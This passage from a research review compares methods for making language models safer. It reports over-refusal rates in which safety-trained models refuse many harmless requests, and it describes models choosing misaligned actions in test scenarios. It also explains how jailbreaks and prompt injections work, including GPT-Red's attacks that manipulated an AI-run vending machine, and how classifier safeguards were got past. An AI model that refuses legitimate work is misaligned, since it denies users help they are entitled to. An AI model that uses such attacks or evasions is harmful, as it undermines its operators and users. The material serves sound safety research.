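Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores directly changes how the objectives compete. A dangerous answer earns nothing however closely it follows the instructions, and the model no longer has to give up all helpfulness to be safe. But as the last row shows, the model can still trade a little safety for more helpfulness. A safe answer's reward can also exceed a dangerous one's by at most 1. If training includes a KL penalty, a lead of 1 offsets reference odds of 10,000 to 1 in favor of the dangerous answer only when $\beta$ is below about 0.11.

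Yuan and colleagues ran one of the few controlled tests of a changed safety objective. They trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to produce safe completions, with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe when the intent was plainly harmless or malicious. Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and alternatives.

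On requests related to wrongdoing, human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. They rated a third fewer of the new version's answers clearly unsafe. Both versions had the same architecture and amount of safety training, so the gains are good evidence that changing the objective can help without increasing model size.

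However, the new version did slightly worse on malicious requests about wrongdoing, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor. Among OpenAI's production models, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers on biological topics were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, but the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

The prompts came from ordinary use, not from people trying to break these models. The method targets the kind of ambiguous request that got past longer reasoning in Zaremba and colleagues' tests, but Yuan and colleagues didn't try it against an automated attacker. Other developers have also moved toward safe and useful answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of such work and proposes a version that keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

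### What safer reasoning costs on harmless requests

Even in models that reason, safety training can still reduce one failure while increasing the other. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three training methods on six open reasoning models. Two earlier methods, SafeChain and R2D, teach models to reason about safety. The paper's own method, PreSafe, teaches the model to decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. A small classifier learns the decisions of a safer model, and its predictions then guide how the reasoning model represents each request internally. The developer discards the classifier after training.

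The table covers three of the six models. Each cell gives the share of harmless requests refused, then the share of harmful requests refused.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | Qwen3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.0% / 34.0% | 7.8% / 49.4% | 11.8% / 73.6% |
| SafeChain | 9.6% / 45.2% | 1.0% / 47.1% | 11.0% / 40.7% |
| R2D | 38.2% / 83.7% | 37.2% / 94.2% | 71.8% / 98.5% |
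| PreSafe | 11.4% / 94.6% | 8.8% / 95.2% | 10.8% / 95.5% |

R2D made Qwen3 refuse nearly every harmful request, but also 71.8% of the harmless ones. It would rank first for that model if only harmful requests were counted. PreSafe did almost as well on harmful requests without refusing so many harmless ones, so the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones depends on the training method.

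Failures remained with PreSafe, though. It raised over-refusal in four of the six models, and all six refused between 7.0% and 13.8% of the harmless requests. Those requests were a sample of ordinary instructions, not prompts chosen because they look dangerous, so a commercial assistant with refusal rates this high would be hard to use. On WildJailbreak, a harder set of disguised requests, attacks still succeeded 14.0% to 24.8% of the time.

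The two DeepSeek models also allow a rough comparison of the effects of size and training. Before PreSafe, the 14-billion-parameter model refused 15 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the 7-billion-parameter one. PreSafe raised the smaller model's refusal rate by 61 points, and afterward the two models refused at almost the same rate. It trained on only about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless prompts.

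### Human values in pretraining

All of these methods start from a model that has already learned to continue harmful text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) changed pretraining itself. Its most successful method automatically scored passages of the pretraining text and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one. The model learned to predict text as usual, but also learned which kind of text follows each marker. The researchers then prompted it with the "good" marker.

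In principle, this method addresses both failure modes. Predicting text no longer conflicts with the safety goal, because training distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable text. The markers also appear throughout pretraining, so they cover far more kinds of text than a separate safety dataset could. In tests on offensive language, personal information and badly formatted code, the method reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback.

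These models had only about 124 million parameters and weren't chat assistants, so the experiment didn't test refusals. Maini, Goyal and colleagues came closer to doing so in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). While training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they filtered and rewrote harmful web text, added examples of refusals and marked harmful passages. Together, these measures lowered the attack success rate on standard safety tests from 38.8% to 8.4% without reducing general performance. Some attacks still succeeded, even though the model can follow fewer disguised requests than a leading one can.

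*Alignment Pretraining* added synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text of 6.9-billion-parameter models. This reduced the share of test scenarios in which the models chose misaligned actions from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but didn't erase it. In the scenarios, the models chose what an AI should do when its interests conflict with people's, which is quite different from refusing a user's request. The result therefore supports the idea that pretraining shapes values, but not that it stops jailbreaks.

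Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats before pretraining models of the same size. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on the subject, but they could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering the data makes the answer to a successful jailbreak less useful, but it does not make the model more likely to refuse.

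The evidence for Wei and colleagues' most radical remedy is therefore encouraging but small in scale. None of these experiments both used a model with more than 7 billion parameters and compared its resistance to jailbreaks with that of a model of the same size given the best available safety training after pretraining.

### Scaling up safety training

OpenAI has gone furthest in the other direction, keeping ordinary pretraining and using far more compute on attacks to train against. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (July 2026) describe a language model trained to attack other models. They used roughly as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production GPT-5 model, and they call it the largest safety training run ever documented.

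GPT-Red mainly concerns prompt injection, not refusals. An attacker can hide hostile instructions in material the model reads. The attacker can also put them in the user's message to override the developer's instructions, which is called direct prompt injection. OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of instruction sources that determines which instructions the model should obey when they conflict.

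The attacker and several defenders train at the same time:

1. The program picks a task, a defender and a place where a realistic attacker could insert text, such as one search result.
2. The attacker gets a goal, such as making the defender leak private data. It tries out attacks on the defender, revises them and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing text that a real attacker couldn't reach.
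4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models, and the cycle repeats.

As a defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. An attacker trained against only one defender tended to settle on a narrow set of attacks. Training against several defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied.

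A smaller experiment gives the clearest evidence that training against better attacks helps. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, a fixed model that could test its attacks on the defender, and an attacker that kept learning. The last produced the fastest improvement and the defender most robust to direct prompt injections it hadn't trained on. Better training attacks therefore improved safety at a fixed model size.

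The full-scale attacker started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. With GPT-5.1 as the target, it found more working attacks than human testers had in the settings of Gray Swan's second competition. It also manipulated a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, cutting prices and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI then used the attacker's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

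| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's settings | Below 4% succeeded |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole field of tasks held out of training | Just over 50% to 89% resisted |
| Human attacks from the competition, run again | All resisted, after correcting one grading error |
| Direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | 95.9% resisted, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

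The first two rows look inconsistent because they measure different things. The first counts all the attacks GPT-Red tried in one exercise. The second includes attacks that researchers selected because they worked especially well, while the model trained on the weaker half. It also includes kinds of task missing from training, such as agentic coding, where the model works with files and other software tools. Some test items had grading errors or no clear right answer, so even a perfect model might not have reached 100%. But the lowest results in the second row are low enough that many of the failures in unfamiliar settings could still be real.

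Even the first figure depends on how many times the attacker tries. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker with 20 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance is probably lower because some settings are much harder to attack than others. GPT-Red's attacks had also shaped GPT-5.6's training, and a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red tends to miss. However, the exercise left out the other protections OpenAI puts around its products, which would have stopped some attacks.

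Human attacks from the competition are a weaker test because people had written them for earlier models, as was the case with the old jailbreaks used to test o1. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also includes every other change OpenAI made between the two, and OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2. The steady gains from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 fit the claim that more safety training works, but only the smaller experiment isolates the effect of that training.

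Wallace and colleagues gave refusals much less attention. They included conversations in which the attacker tried to draw out forbidden information. A judge scored how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful possible one, and the defender could lower the score by refusing or by completing the request safely. But the researchers acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on such jailbreaks, on attacks spread over several messages and on images. They report no results for refusals, and they list over-refusal among the things they measured but give no figure for it.

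Progress may be slower on refusals than on prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the hierarchy usually makes clear whose instruction counts, and a program can often check whether the attack worked. A harmful request may come from the user the model is supposed to help, and whether an answer is too dangerous can be a matter of degree. Zaremba and colleagues likewise found that longer reasoning worked best where the rule was clear.

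The method mainly addresses mismatched generalization by widening what safety training covers. The instruction hierarchy also removes one kind of competing objective by telling the model which of two instructions to follow. Adversarial training made Howe and colleagues' small classifiers more robust, but an attacker who increased compute at the same rate still succeeded more often. Wallace and colleagues don't report a comparable measure, so their results leave unclear whether a much larger run has changed that balance.

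### Classifiers outside the model

Developers can also accept that some jailbreaks will work and try to catch the results. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic describe two filters, one that checks prompts and one that checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow or block, and had a language model generate training examples from it in many languages and styles. To cover a new threat, the company can change the list and generate new examples.

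These filters largely avoid competing objectives because they only classify text and don't have to follow the user's instructions. They remain vulnerable to mismatched generalization if they lack safety-capability parity with the main model.

No one found a universal jailbreak for the first version in more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version lowered the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. When Anthropic invited the public to attack it in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels of the test, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

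Some attackers had disguised harmful material so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous alone. The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), therefore evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A lightweight first check examines the main model's internal activity and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more compute. Using the main model's own processing brings the safeguard somewhat closer to parity with the model and helps keep the added compute to about 1%. The system blocks 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

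Despite that record, such systems can still be broken, as the UK AI Security Institute showed a month later with its automated attack on the best-defended systems. The refusal rate is low partly because Anthropic built the classifiers mainly to block help with weapons of mass destruction, which few harmless users ask about in detail. A filter for fraud or ordinary hacking would have to tell apart many more harmful and harmless requests that look alike.

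A classifier also doesn't change the model's own behaviour. If someone removes the classifier, or steals the model and runs it without one, the old jailbreaks work again. A classifier therefore works around the failures of refusal training without removing them.

### Two readings of the gains

These results can be read as confirming Wei and colleagues' prediction. Safe RLHF made a model of fixed size much safer, and safe completion improved on refusal training when architecture and the amount of safety training were equal. PreSafe improved the safety of a 7-billion-parameter model far more than doubling its size would have. In each case, the developer changed what the training rewarded or covered. OpenAI would have had little reason to spend a production-sized budget on GPT-Red if scale alone had been enough.

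Wei and colleagues may instead have been too pessimistic about ordinary training. They thought that fully resolving competing objectives might require human values in pretraining. But Safe RLHF kept the objective terms they blamed, and deliberative alignment, safe completion and GPT-Red all begin after pretraining. On this view, early safety training was too small; Meta, for example, stopped writing demonstrations after a few thousand. A conventionally pretrained model could become safe enough if it had enough attacks to learn from.

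The first reading has more direct support because it requires only that the safety method change or grow. The second requires failures to become rare enough to tolerate, and the best evidence for that concerns prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues themselves write that robustness is far from solved. Newer versions also don't always handle refusals better. Claude Mythos 5.1 did somewhat worse than other recent Claude models on single harmful requests.

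The two readings overlap because much of the new safety training depends on general ability. Deliberative alignment needs a model that can reason about a written policy, and GPT-Red needed a strong model to invent attacks. Yuan and colleagues also saw larger gains in GPT-5 than in their controlled experiment, and they suggest that stronger models learn safe completion better. Scaling may therefore help most by making better safety training possible, but developers still have to do that training.

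To separate the effects of scale and safety training, a developer could train a small and a large model from one family to resist the same attacker, with equal compute for safety training, and then test their refusals with a different attacker. If the larger model ended up much safer without refusing more harmless requests, that would be strong evidence that scale makes safety training more effective. If both levelled off at a similar failure rate, the case for changing pretraining would be much stronger. OpenAI has the tools for such an experiment, but GPT-Red's published results don't include one.
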